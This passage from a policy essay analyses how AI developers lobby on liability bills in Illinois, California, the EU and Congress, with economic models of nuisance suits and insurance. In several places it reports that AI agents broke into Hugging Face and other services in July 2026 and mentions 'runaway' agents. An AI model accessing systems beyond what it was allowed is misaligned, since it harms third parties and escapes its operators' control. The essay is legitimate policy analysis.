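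Another theory, from a commenter on Miller's post, was that the sponsors had written a best-case bill to leave room for negotiation. If OpenAI saw the bill that way, it may have wanted some relief from liability without expecting this much.

### How far the reversal weakens the evidence

In the earlier illustration, a company's request for relief from catastrophic liability raised the probability that liability binds from 50% to 80%. OpenAI endorsed a bill that contained such relief, but whether it asked for the relief is unknown. A company might support a bill because of a single useful provision, so an endorsement would be weaker evidence than a request even without the reversal.

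OpenAI's reversal weakens the evidence further, but only slightly. Experts had told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. By May, OpenAI had little chance of getting the protection, and continuing to support the bill would have brought more bad publicity. A company would have had good reason to disown the bill at that point whether it badly wanted the protection or had never cared about it.

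Anthropic's opposition has the same weakness. The shield would have protected Anthropic too, so opposing it was in principle a small sacrifice. But the company probably wouldn't have received that protection anyway, and opposing the shield let it criticize a competitor.

OpenAI's behavior best fits a company that would like relief from liability for catastrophes, but not enough to defend it in public. This modestly supports the first step of the argument from lobbying but offers little support for the second, since a judgment-proof company would also want that relief.

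### The bill that passed

In April Anthropic was supporting another Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents, and would have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill might have led to weak claims, but a developer could also have reduced this liability by making its chatbot safer for children, so Anthropic's support is an example of a company accepting an increase in M.

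The bill became SB 315, which both companies had endorsed by mid-May. It requires the largest developers to follow a published safety framework and, from 2028, to hire independent auditors. Illinois lawmakers passed it overwhelmingly that spring and sent it to Governor Pritzker, who was expected to sign it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the final bill as narrowly focused on the most severe harms, with enforcement by the attorney general and no private right of action. Lawmakers had apparently dropped the liability for harm to children, but it is unclear when or at whose request.

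OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which included neither the liability shield OpenAI had favored nor the new liability Anthropic had favored. The bill left injured people's rights to sue roughly unchanged. Both companies also accepted the kind of audit that the industry had fought in New York, which would be surprising if K were the main obstacle. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and by the time OpenAI supported the bill, it wanted states to adopt similar laws that Congress could copy.

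### Proposals after the July breaches

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and several other services in July 2026, and that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. Porcaro argued that strict liability, which American tort law already applies to unusually dangerous activities, suits such cases because nobody can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to computer systems.

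The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* turns this idea into a model bill that any state could adopt. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable if an AI model killed 100 people, seriously hurt 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could bring their own lawsuits. These thresholds are close to those in Illinois's SB 3444, so the two bills cover many of the same disasters but treat them in opposite ways. A developer whose carelessness caused a $2 billion accident would owe nothing under SB 3444. Under the model bill, it would owe $2 billion whether or not it had been careful.

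Under the model bill, if several frontier developers had contributed to a harmful AI model, a victim could collect the full damages from any of them, which helps when one of them cannot pay. The companies would then divide the damages among themselves. The bill also covers whoever runs a developer's AI work day to day, which makes it harder to escape liability by putting a risky model into a thinly funded subsidiary. But like SB 1047, it does not require insurance or minimum assets, so victims would still go unpaid if a disaster cost more than all the responsible developers could pay together.

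The model bill exempts passive investors, cloud providers, and businesses that only build on or use a frontier model. It would not help the phishing victims because their $10 million loss is far below the threshold.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a narrower proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, around the time of a Senate hearing on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to both. Hawley had earlier worked with Senator Dick Durbin on a bill to apply product liability law to AI (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

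Recklessness is also where SB 3444's shield would have stopped protecting a developer. A company could therefore consistently support both bills, and its support for the AI Agent Accountability Act would be little evidence of how it viewed liability for mere carelessness. Existing tort law already covers reckless conduct, so the criminal penalties may be the larger change. A headline from Murphy's office, carried by Targeted News Service, said the proposal would force developers to put safety first "or Face Prison Time". Unlike damages, a prison sentence can deter an executive whose company could not pay a court judgment.

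The hearing also produced stricter suggestions. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone. He also suggested letting people sue developers under the federal computer crime law. Ohm thought criminal law might be hard to apply to AI agents because it often requires proof of intent, a test lawmakers wrote with people in mind. Hawley complained that as soon as AI executives admit their product is out of control, they add, "But we're not responsible for it."

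Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents that harm them. The phishing victims are such third parties. If the CLAIM Act raised the share of victims who recover their losses from one in five to two in five, monitoring would save the developer $2.4 million in damages and cost $2 million, so the developer would buy it. Of the four federal and model proposals, this one comes closest to addressing the ordinary harms that companies can expect every year.

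A Senate discussion draft from March, before the breaches, combines liability with an override of some state AI laws, which companies have asked for. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm and make them liable if they failed. According to PYMNTS, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft also includes third-party audits and would end Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

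A company that dislikes both liability and differing state laws would have to decide which is worse. Suppose complying with different state laws costs a developer $30 million a year, and the new federal duty would cost it $20 million a year in damages. If the draft ended all the state costs, the developer would save $10 million a year and should support it. But Barnes & Thornburg points out that states could still pass stronger protections, and that much general state law would survive. If the draft ended only half of the state costs, the developer would lose $5 million a year and should oppose it. A company's opposition could therefore mean that it fears liability, or only that it thinks the draft would leave too much state law in place.

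### Which positions the companies have taken

In the table, "silent" means that no public position has turned up.

| Proposal | What it would do to liability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Remove it for mass harm, unless intentional or reckless | Supported the bill in April, disowned the shield in May | Opposed |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Add liability for harm to children | Silent on that provision | Supported |
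| Illinois SB 315 | Add no private right to sue | Supported | Supported |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Make it strict for catastrophes | Silent | Silent |
| Trump America AI Act | Add a federal duty of care and override some state laws | Silent | Silent |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Add civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Replied without taking a position | Silent |
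| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue | Silent | Silent |

No position from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI on any of these proposals has turned up either.

OpenAI replied on the AI Agent Accountability Act after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing. A spokesperson said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks and looked forward to working with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar." A company could say this whether it planned to support the bill or weaken it.

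In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills. It covered testing, audits, incident reports, child safety and biological threats, but did not mention liability. It also proposed requiring developers to tell an organization promptly when their model has broken into the organization's systems and accessed, changed or destroyed protected data. This might help victims more than some liability bills would, because nobody can sue over a break-in they don't know about. OpenAI may have been thinking only of safety, but the proposal would raise developers' M if Congress adopted it.

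Altman has also floated liability for AI cyberattacks, the idea that came up in Stanciuc's coverage of the European Parliament's October debate. His exact words have not turned up, so it is unclear whether he meant that developers or the people who use their models should pay, and whether liability would depend on carelessness. His other public remarks don't settle this. On July 29 he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation but had not discussed specific proposals, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. In October, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his view that society must accept some bad uses of AI but not catastrophic risks. A suggestion that doesn't specify who is responsible for the harm, a standard of fault or a bill commits him to nothing, so it should carry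 almost no weight as support for liability.

Data on political spending doesn't fill these gaps. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One cited in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. That total covers every subject they lobbied on, and nothing ties any of it to liability. In California, Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media thought Newsom might give in to the tech industry on SB 53 because he needed its money. Even if Steyer was right, the money could not have bought relief from liability for catastrophic harm, because the bill no longer included that liability.

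### Support because liability would cost little

Companies don't always oppose liability. Some have supported it or turned down protection from it, and the simplest explanation is that they don't expect to pay much.

If AI companies judge liability rules by how much they would have to pay, they should support rules with low payouts and avoid the expensive ones, and they roughly have. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which only an attorney general can enforce. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company it covers, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has endorsed a proposal for strict liability or for easier private lawsuits over AI agents. Even turning down a liability shield may cost a company little, if Ryan Calo is right that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law.

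But existing law may cost developers more than this suggests. Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened, without looking inside the AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the car. The same reasoning might apply to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, so the company can't be sure that existing law will cost it little.

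The companies also don't seem to think a disaster is unlikely. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning for the backlash after a catastrophic incident, and that top AI executives and researchers consider a major one inevitable. Axios cited no specific sources. If the report is accurate, the companies can expect low liability costs only because they think courts won't hold them responsible or because they couldn't pay the full damages. Either would be a reason to doubt that existing liability will make them careful.

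The low-cost explanation is weakest for SB 3261, so Anthropic's support for that bill needs a different one. Harm to children is more common than mass death, and a developer can afford to pay the damages, so the developer can't count on being judgment-proof.

### Support because rivals would pay more

SB 3261's child provision would have cost some developers more than others. If Anthropic expected to face fewer claims from children and their parents than OpenAI, which was already facing lawsuits over users' deaths, the provision would have given Anthropic an advantage (B). Fortune presented the Illinois fight as part of a continuing feud between the two companies. Anthropic may also have thought that developers should pay when their products hurt children. Its support is consistent with either motive, and perhaps both.

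Developers of open models could lose the most from the Future of Life Institute's bill. For five years after releasing a model, a developer that publishes it would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any use of it or by any model derived from it. If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a foreseeable $2 billion disaster, a company that publishes it has an expected liability of about $10 million over the five years. If a company that keeps a similar model on its own computers can prevent nine-tenths of the disasters by monitoring users, its expected liability is about $1 million.

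A developer of closed models could therefore support such a bill mainly to burden its open competitors. Kahn warns that strict liability could limit open-source AI, and he quotes Altman on "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models. Liability for cyberattacks would suit a company that expected most of them to come from other companies' models.

OpenAI has not acted much like a company trying to burden open competitors, though. The institute's bill would be a convenient way to do that, and OpenAI has not endorsed it. In September Lehane wrote that rules for frontier safety should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and noted that OpenAI had signed a letter supporting open models. He also wanted frontier rules to apply only to a few rich laboratories, which would spare most smaller competitors. After July, OpenAI could hardly assume that a liability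 rule for cyberattacks would mainly affect others, because its own agents had carried out the best-known attacks.

Strict liability could also favor large developers. Kahn thinks it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for what its customers do with a model may prefer to sell the finished product itself, because that gives it more control. A developer with that plan might mind liability less than its customers would, even though the developer would pay the damages. No company has given this as a reason for supporting a bill.

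### Support because of public pressure

OpenAI's changes of position mostly followed bad publicity. It endorsed SB 3444 in April, then disowned the bill's liability shield in May after a month of criticism. After the July breaches, Altman spoke in favor of federal legislation. In August OpenAI said SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. Fortune suggested that this could help the company show regulators and investors that it favored safe AI development. In September Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning the earlier lobbying.

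Lehane gave a different reason for the September endorsements. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI systems could do. That is plausible, and the breaches may also have convinced people at OpenAI that the risks were larger than they had thought. It is hard to separate the effects of the breaches, the criticism and the more capable models because all three came within a few months. The May reversal is the best evidence that public pressure had an effect, since it came before the breaches and concerned the provision that critics had singled out.

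If pressure explains the companies' support, they should give way first on popular measures that cost them little. On September 29, 2026, AI executives signed a White House document declaring that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Kahn, the administration ordered frontier developers the following month to disclose known incidents with runaway agents and to help the affected organizations repair the damage. Such an order resembles liability in that the developer bears some of the cost, but it doesn't give victims a right to compensation that they can enforce themselves.

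By autumn 2026 OpenAI had come to support audits, incident reports and mandatory federal safety rules, all of which would add to K. It had not endorsed any proposal that would make it easier for injured people to recover money from developers. That difference is better evidence about M than anything in the 2024 letters, because the company had shown it would change its mind about other costs. Still, the CLAIM Act was only a discussion draft, and companies often wait for a final text before taking a public position. They may also be negotiating in private, as SB 53's opponents did in Wiener's office.

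## Testing whether companies fear weak lawsuits and bad publicity instead

A company may oppose rules that make lawsuits easier because it expects to lose strong cases, or because it expects to settle weak ones. If it fears weak suits, its opposition reflects N, the cost of those suits, and perhaps R, damage to its reputation. A liability rule could then cost the company a lot without giving it a reason to take more care.

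AI developers have more reason than most companies to fear weak lawsuits. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot that harms none of them, and 100,000 of them have a mental health crisis in a given year. Many will have discussed it with the chatbot, and some transcripts will contain a sentence that looks terrible in court. If one in 1,000 of the people in crisis sues and each suit costs $300,000 to defend, the developer loses $30 million a year. That is close to the expected loss of $40 million a year in the earlier catastrophe example for the company that could pay only $20 billion. But no safety work would reduce the $30 million, because the chatbot didn't cause any of the crises.

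### Why a company pays to end a claim it would win

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) gives the standard explanation. In its example, a plaintiff spends $25 to file a claim for $1,000. He has a 1% chance of winning at trial, and a trial would cost him $100, so he would never go to trial. But if the defendant ignores the claim, the court will award the plaintiff the full $1,000 by default, and defending against the claim would cost $200. The defendant will therefore pay up to $200 to settle, even though both sides know that the plaintiff would give up if the defendant fought.

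Suppose the defendant's cost of defense is b, the plaintiff's cost of going to trial is a, his chance of winning is p, and the award is w. If pw is less than a, the plaintiff won't go to trial, and he can extract at most b. If pw is greater than a, his threat to go to trial is real, and he can extract up to b + pw. Either way, he can't get more than w.

The plaintiff's chance of winning affects only the second amount. A developer that takes more care and cuts that chance from 1% to 0.5% still pays up to $200 to end the weak claim. In a stronger case from the same paper, the plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $1,000 and a trial would cost him $250, so he can demand $900. If more care cut his chance to 40%, he could demand only $600. The defendant would probably win that case too, but $400 of the $600 comes from the merit of the claim. So the fact that a company settled a case it would probably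 have won doesn't prove that it was paying off a nuisance claim.

Rosenberg and Shavell also described conditions under which nuisance suits fail. A defendant facing many similar suits can spread the cost of its defense. If 1,000 plaintiffs sue over related facts, and the defendant spends $20,000 on the common issues and $50 on each case, its average cost is $70 instead of $200. It can also fight a few cases to get a reputation for toughness. Large AI developers are in this position because many claims would concern the same AI model, but a startup facing its first lawsuit is not. If the loser pays both sides' legal costs, nuisance suits disappear from Rosenberg and Shavell's model, because a defendant that fights gets its $200 back.

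In *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, Bebchuk (1987) doubted that this explanation covers every such suit, because defendants often need to spend very little before the plaintiff must spend too. He argued that a defendant may also settle because it cannot tell which plaintiffs would go to trial. A plaintiff knows more than the defendant about his own injuries and what a trial would cost him.

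In a simplified version of Bebchuk's argument, 100 people sue a developer. Sixty have real injuries and would win $100,000 each at trial. The other 40 have no case and would drop out before trial, but the developer can't tell who they are. A trial costs each side $30,000, so a genuine claimant will settle for $70,000. Offering everyone $70,000 costs the developer $7 million. Refusing everyone leads to 60 trials at $130,000 each, or $7.8 million. So the developer settles with all 100 and pays $2.8 million to people it never harmed.

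If only 50 of the 100 claims were genuine, refusing would cost $6.5 million, so the developer would refuse and the weak claimants would get nothing. In Bebchuk's full model, too, the defendant is less likely to make an offer when a larger share of suits is weak. Filing many weak claims is therefore partly self-defeating, but it also hurts genuine claimants, who get lower offers and end up in court more often.

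The two models differ on forced disclosure of evidence. Rosenberg and Shavell noted that a plaintiff can ask for information that is expensive to prepare, which raises the amount a defendant would pay to settle. Bebchuk pointed out that disclosure also helps a defendant find out which claims are weak. The withdrawn EU directive provided only for orders making companies disclose evidence to claimants, so companies would have borne the expense of disclosure without getting help identifying weak claims.

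### How often weak claims succeed

Some of the best evidence on weak lawsuits comes from medical malpractice, because doctors can review the files and judge whether anyone made a mistake. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) randomly sampled 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Specialist physicians spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and rated their confidence that a medical error had caused the injury.

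The reviewers found no error in 37% of the claims. Claimants received payment in 28% of the claims with an injury but no error, compared with 73% of those with an error. Claims that involved an error but went unpaid made up 16% of all claims, more than the 10% that were paid without an error. Claims without errors accounted for 13% to 16% of total costs, depending on how the researchers treated close calls.

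These numbers partly support the fear of weak suits. A defendant that made no mistake had more than a one in four chance of paying once someone filed a claim, and the average payment in those cases was $313,205. But care still mattered a great deal. The chance of payment multiplied by the average payment was about $88,000 for a claim without an error and about $383,000 for a claim with one.

Most of the money paid on claims without errors doesn't look like nuisance payments either. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, a defendant never pays more than its defense costs to end a claim that the plaintiff would drop. Defense costs averaged $52,521 across the sample and $112,968 for claims that went to trial, both far below the average payment. Insurers took 23% of the claims without errors to trial, compared with 10% of the claims with errors, and won nearly all of the trials on claims without errors.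 They seem to have paid mainly when they weren't sure who would win.

The study has weaknesses. The reviewers could see how each case had ended, which may have led them to find errors in claims that insurers had paid. Two reviewers of the same file often disagreed about missed diagnoses. In earlier studies, insurers paid between 16% and 59% of the claims that researchers judged to lack merit. Weak suits would be a much more serious problem if the true figure were near 59%.

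Weak claims could be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine, because doctors have long-established standards to compare a colleague's work with, whereas developers are still working out what a careful release looks like. If insurers and juries can't tell careful developers from careless ones, more of the money will go to weak claims. The danger is smaller for harms that are hard to fabricate, such as a power grid failure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, argued that excessive litigation is most worrying where injuries are common even when everyone is careful, as in healthcare, and least worrying where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as with extreme risks.

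### Checking the predictions against the bills

If companies mainly fear weak lawsuits, they should object most to private rights of action, liability for small harms and forced disclosure of evidence. They should object much less to rules that only a public official can enforce, and to rules that apply only to disasters.

| Prediction | California | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies object to private lawsuits | Not tested | Fits | Fails for Anthropic |
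| Companies accept enforcement by officials | Mostly fails | Not tested | Fits |
| Companies mind small harms more than disasters | Fails | Not tested | Fails |
| Companies object to disclosing evidence | Partly fits | Fits | Not tested |

California is the hardest case for this explanation. SB 1047 gave private plaintiffs no new right to sue and was aimed at catastrophes, yet the industry fought it harder than any other AI bill of its time. Opponents may have worried that the safety protocols it required companies to publish would help private plaintiffs under existing law, but they hardly mention this in their letters. Fear of private suits also can't explain why companies opposed SB 1047 more strongly than SB 53, since both bills left enforcement to the Attorney General.

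The broader negligence bills that Dean Ball saw advancing in other states support the same conclusion. They would presumably have covered many more everyday disputes, so companies afraid of nuisance suits should have opposed them first.

The European evidence fits this explanation better. Insurance Europe warned that disclosure would encourage abusive litigation, and its view is useful here because insurers pay to defend weak claims as well as strong ones. The Italian government had a similar worry, though it had no damages to avoid. But most member states make the loser pay the winner's legal costs, which should discourage the claims that Rosenberg and Shavell described. Smaller firms are less able to spread the cost of defending many cases, yet they were among the more willing to ease the burden of proof. The 12 associations that asked for the proposal's withdrawal in 2025 stressed complexity,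 cost and investment, not groundless suits.

The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 applied only to mass harm, so it would have done almost nothing for a developer worried about nuisance suits. OpenAI more likely supported the bill because it wanted harmonized rules or relief from M, the expected payments on well-founded claims. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which covered severe emotional distress in children. This harm is real but hard to measure and easy to allege, so a company that mainly feared weak suits would have asked lawmakers to remove it from the bill.

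Both companies supported SB 315, which only an attorney general can enforce. That support fits a fear of weak lawsuits, but a fear of well-founded claims would explain it equally well.

Developers' reactions to two 2026 proposals would better distinguish these explanations. The Future of Life Institute's model bill allows private suits only over catastrophes, while Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would help people sue over everyday harm by AI agents. A developer that fears weak suits should object more to the CLAIM Act, whereas one that could pay for a disaster and mainly fears having to should object more to the model bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have not taken a public position on either.

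Fear of weak lawsuits therefore explains part of the European campaign and probably some of the companies' reluctance to support easier lawsuits over chatbots and agents. It is a poor explanation for the opposition to catastrophe bills, which frontier developers have fought hardest over.

### Whether a lawsuit adds to the bad publicity

A liability rule can hurt a company's reputation only by adding publicity beyond what the accident itself would bring. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital network. The news breaks the same day, and the developer loses $500 million of business. A trial three years later revives the story and costs the developer another $20 million of business. Reputational harm from the rule can therefore add to the developer's opposition by at most $20 million multiplied by the small chance that both the accident and the trial happen.

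A single user's injury is different because the lawsuit may create nearly all of the publicity. For example, a family may be the only people who know that a chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself. The threat of publicity also makes weak claims more valuable. If a developer would pay $300,000 to avoid defending a case and another $1 million to keep it out of the papers, a plaintiff who can offer silence can demand up to $1.3 million, as long as he is suing for at least that much.

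Anthropic has described the first kind of damage to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's AI "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry" even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. This damage could occur without a lawsuit, and Anthropic can't prevent it by being careful itself. A developer worried about this has a reason to favor liability for everyone, because liability might make its rivals more careful.

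A company that fought liability mainly to protect its reputation should also fight whistleblower protections, incident reports and published safety plans, all of which can embarrass it without a lawsuit. The record is mixed. Anthropic thought SB 1047's whistleblower rules were too broad, and opponents of SB 53 complained about exposing trade secrets. But Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about whistleblowers in 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI was proposing that developers be required to tell organizations when a model had broken into their systems, which would produce the kind of bad publicity such a company would want to avoid.

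Reputation does help explain how companies lobby. OpenAI's retreat over SB 3444 suggests that openly asking for less liability can damage a company's reputation, so companies may ask in private instead. If they do, public opposition will understate how much they dislike a rule.

### Lawsuits already under way

Companies have said little in public about what they expect liability to cost, so we need other evidence. Many of the dozen or so private suits against OpenAI concern deaths or mental distress after conversations with a chatbot. Causation is hardest to establish in cases like these, and even a careful developer could face some of them.

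Kovacs reports that OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks on other organizations. There is little doubt that the July break-ins happened or whose agents were responsible, so any dispute over them is likely to be about fault and the size of the losses. The claim therefore doesn't look like a nuisance suit. As in the phishing example, the people harmed may have had no dealings with the developer.

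State officials have less reason than a private plaintiff to sue for a small settlement, though an elected attorney general may want the headlines. So the eight state suits filed in October 2026 are some evidence that officials see serious claims, and they also show that state enforcement can be expensive for a developer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic also disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He left open whether an innocent user should pay for something nobody foresaw.

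None of these suits has yet established how often AI developers will have to pay. A judge has allowed claims against Character.AI to proceed, but Rosenberg and Shavell pointed out that a skilled plaintiff can usually write a complaint that survives an early motion to dismiss. Claims in the malpractice sample ended an average of five years after the injury. If AI cases take as long, good data on strong and weak cases won't be available until around 2030.

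Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to end a copyright case, and Sellers notes that its insurance did not cover the full amount. No company spends anything like that much defending a single lawsuit, so by Rosenberg and Shavell's formula, nearly all of the payment must reflect pw, a real chance of having to pay a very large award. The settlement shows that existing law can impose a large M on an AI developer. But the case was about copying books, not injuries caused by a model, so it is weak evidence of what courts would do after an accident.

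### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned investors that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its AI agents do, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Press Journal. It also said courts have not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, which could decide whether product liability applies. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. A company that agrees to these in return for business is evidently willing to accept some M when the terms are good enough.

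None of this evidence isolates the fear of weak suits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) summarizes the expected results of a severe incident as liability, regulatory costs and lost customer trust, which groups M, K and R together. Anthropic also warned of "significant and unpredictable" claims over agents, which may be strong or weak.

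The larger problem is that companies routinely list remote risks in these documents. Leaving out a risk that later materializes can lead to a lawsuit, while including one that never does has almost no downside. Anthropic's list is long enough to cover nearly every risk a lawyer can think of. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in its 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600.

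Suppose a developer would warn about catastrophic liability with 95% probability if it expected that liability to affect its decisions, and with 85% probability if it didn't. A reader who was 50% confident that the developer expected this effect should be only about 53% confident after seeing the warning. The warning is no better as evidence than lobbying.

A filing can also understate risks, because the company is trying to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called much of the filing repetitive boilerplate and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

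The financial figures are more useful than the warnings. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. It now looks more like the $100 billion company in the catastrophe example than the $20 billion one, so it has less reason than in 2024 to ignore a large judgment. But it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. If a disaster destroyed its business, its suppliers would compete for the same money with the victims, who might get much less than $100 billion.

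### What insurers can tell us

Weak suits are in principle a good risk to insure because they are frequent enough to predict and small enough to pool. Liability policies also commonly cover the cost of a legal defense. A company that feared only weak suits could cover much of that risk with a yearly premium. It could not insure against a catastrophe in the same way. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover one, and Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* reports that the company also warned that its current policies may not give "sufficient coverage". Both warnings concern the size of the harm, which suggests that the liability Anthropic can't pass to insurers is mostly M.

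Chatbot suits may not be so easy to insure yet. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to handle self-driving car crashes well, since these are visible and common, but to struggle to predict harms such as a chatbot's failure to raise the alarm about a suicidal user. Insurers have been surprised before, and doubled or tripled premiums for many cyber policies after ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020.

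An insurer can also respond with an exclusion, a clause that removes AI losses from a policy. An exclusion alone doesn't show whether the insurer fears good claims or bad ones, since without it the insurer would have to pay for both. More specific terms are better evidence. An insurer worried about nuisance suits might limit what it pays for legal defense, while one worried that a single faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once would limit its total payout. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the worry about simultaneous losses in cyber insurance, where insurers have been cautious about taking on risk and have kept deductibles high.

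The price of a developer's liability insurance could give a rough estimate of its expected costs. If an insurer sold $500 million of cover for $10 million a year, it would have to expect claims and legal costs of less than $10 million a year to make a profit, and it would lose money if its forecast was too low. But the estimate would combine M and N, and it would leave out losses above $500 million, which are the ones that matter for catastrophes. A developer may also buy cover because its customers or investors insist on it. Still, buying it suggests that somebody expects existing law to cost the developer something. As Weil and Arnold point out, a company that expected never to be liable would have no reason to insure against harming others.

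Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed that it is paying more for directors' and officers' insurance. This insurance protects executives against suits over how they run the company, often brought by shareholders, so the higher payments are weak evidence about what Anthropic expects to owe people its models injure.

### Whether fear of weak suits would make AI safer

Even if companies fear weak suits, that fear might make them more careful. In *The Impact of Frivolous Lawsuits on Deterrence*, Stone and Miceli (2013) note that companies usually pay for less harm than they cause, because some victims never sue and those who do bear their own legal costs. Payments on weak claims can make up part of the difference. In their model, weak suits "piggyback" on real accidents. For example, a supermarket can't easily dismiss a fake fall if customers really slip on its floors.

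In the example with 100 claimants, the developer was paying $7 million to settle with 60 genuine claimants and 40 weak ones. If better safeguards prevented 20 of the genuine injuries, only half of the remaining 80 claims would be genuine. The developer would then do better by refusing to settle, and the 40 trials would cost it $5.2 million, a saving of $1.8 million. Without any weak suits, the safeguards would save it only $1.4 million, the cost of 20 settlements. If the safeguards cost $1.6 million, the developer would buy them only because of the weak suits.

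This is an expensive way to get safeguards, because the 40 trials cost the two sides $2.4 million and the safeguards prevent $2 million of injuries. Stone and Miceli do not recommend more frivolous suits, and they concede that it may be hard to tell when the suits do any good.

Weak suits can also make a company do less of a risky activity. If groundless claims rise with the number of users, the developer has a reason to serve fewer people or drop the uses that attract the most claims. It might withdraw a companion chatbot for teenagers or stop answering medical questions. That would prevent some real injuries but also take away advice that helps people.

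Fear of weak lawsuits mostly leads companies to take precautions that do little about catastrophic risk. Weak suits follow common injuries, and catastrophes don't produce a steady stream of minor injuries that would attract them. A developer can withdraw a companion chatbot and keep training the same model, which might help someone build a weapon. Agents are the best counterexample. An agent with broad access to a customer's systems can delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, and disputes over such losses will include many weak claims. A developer that limits its agents' access to avoid those claims also limits the damage an agent could do if it got out of control.

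The cost of weak suits is also likely to be too small to change the company's decision. In the catastrophe example, safety work costing $60 million a year would have saved the $20 billion company only $20 million in expected damages. Even if the same work also ended all $30 million of weak suits from the chatbot example, the total saving would be $50 million, which is less than the work costs, so the company still wouldn't do it.

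Fear of lawsuits could increase catastrophic risk if it discourages testing, as Ramakrishnan worries. A plaintiff with a weak case about a chatbot can request the same internal test results that would alert engineers to a dangerous model.

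## Checking whether liability that earlier industries fought changed their conduct

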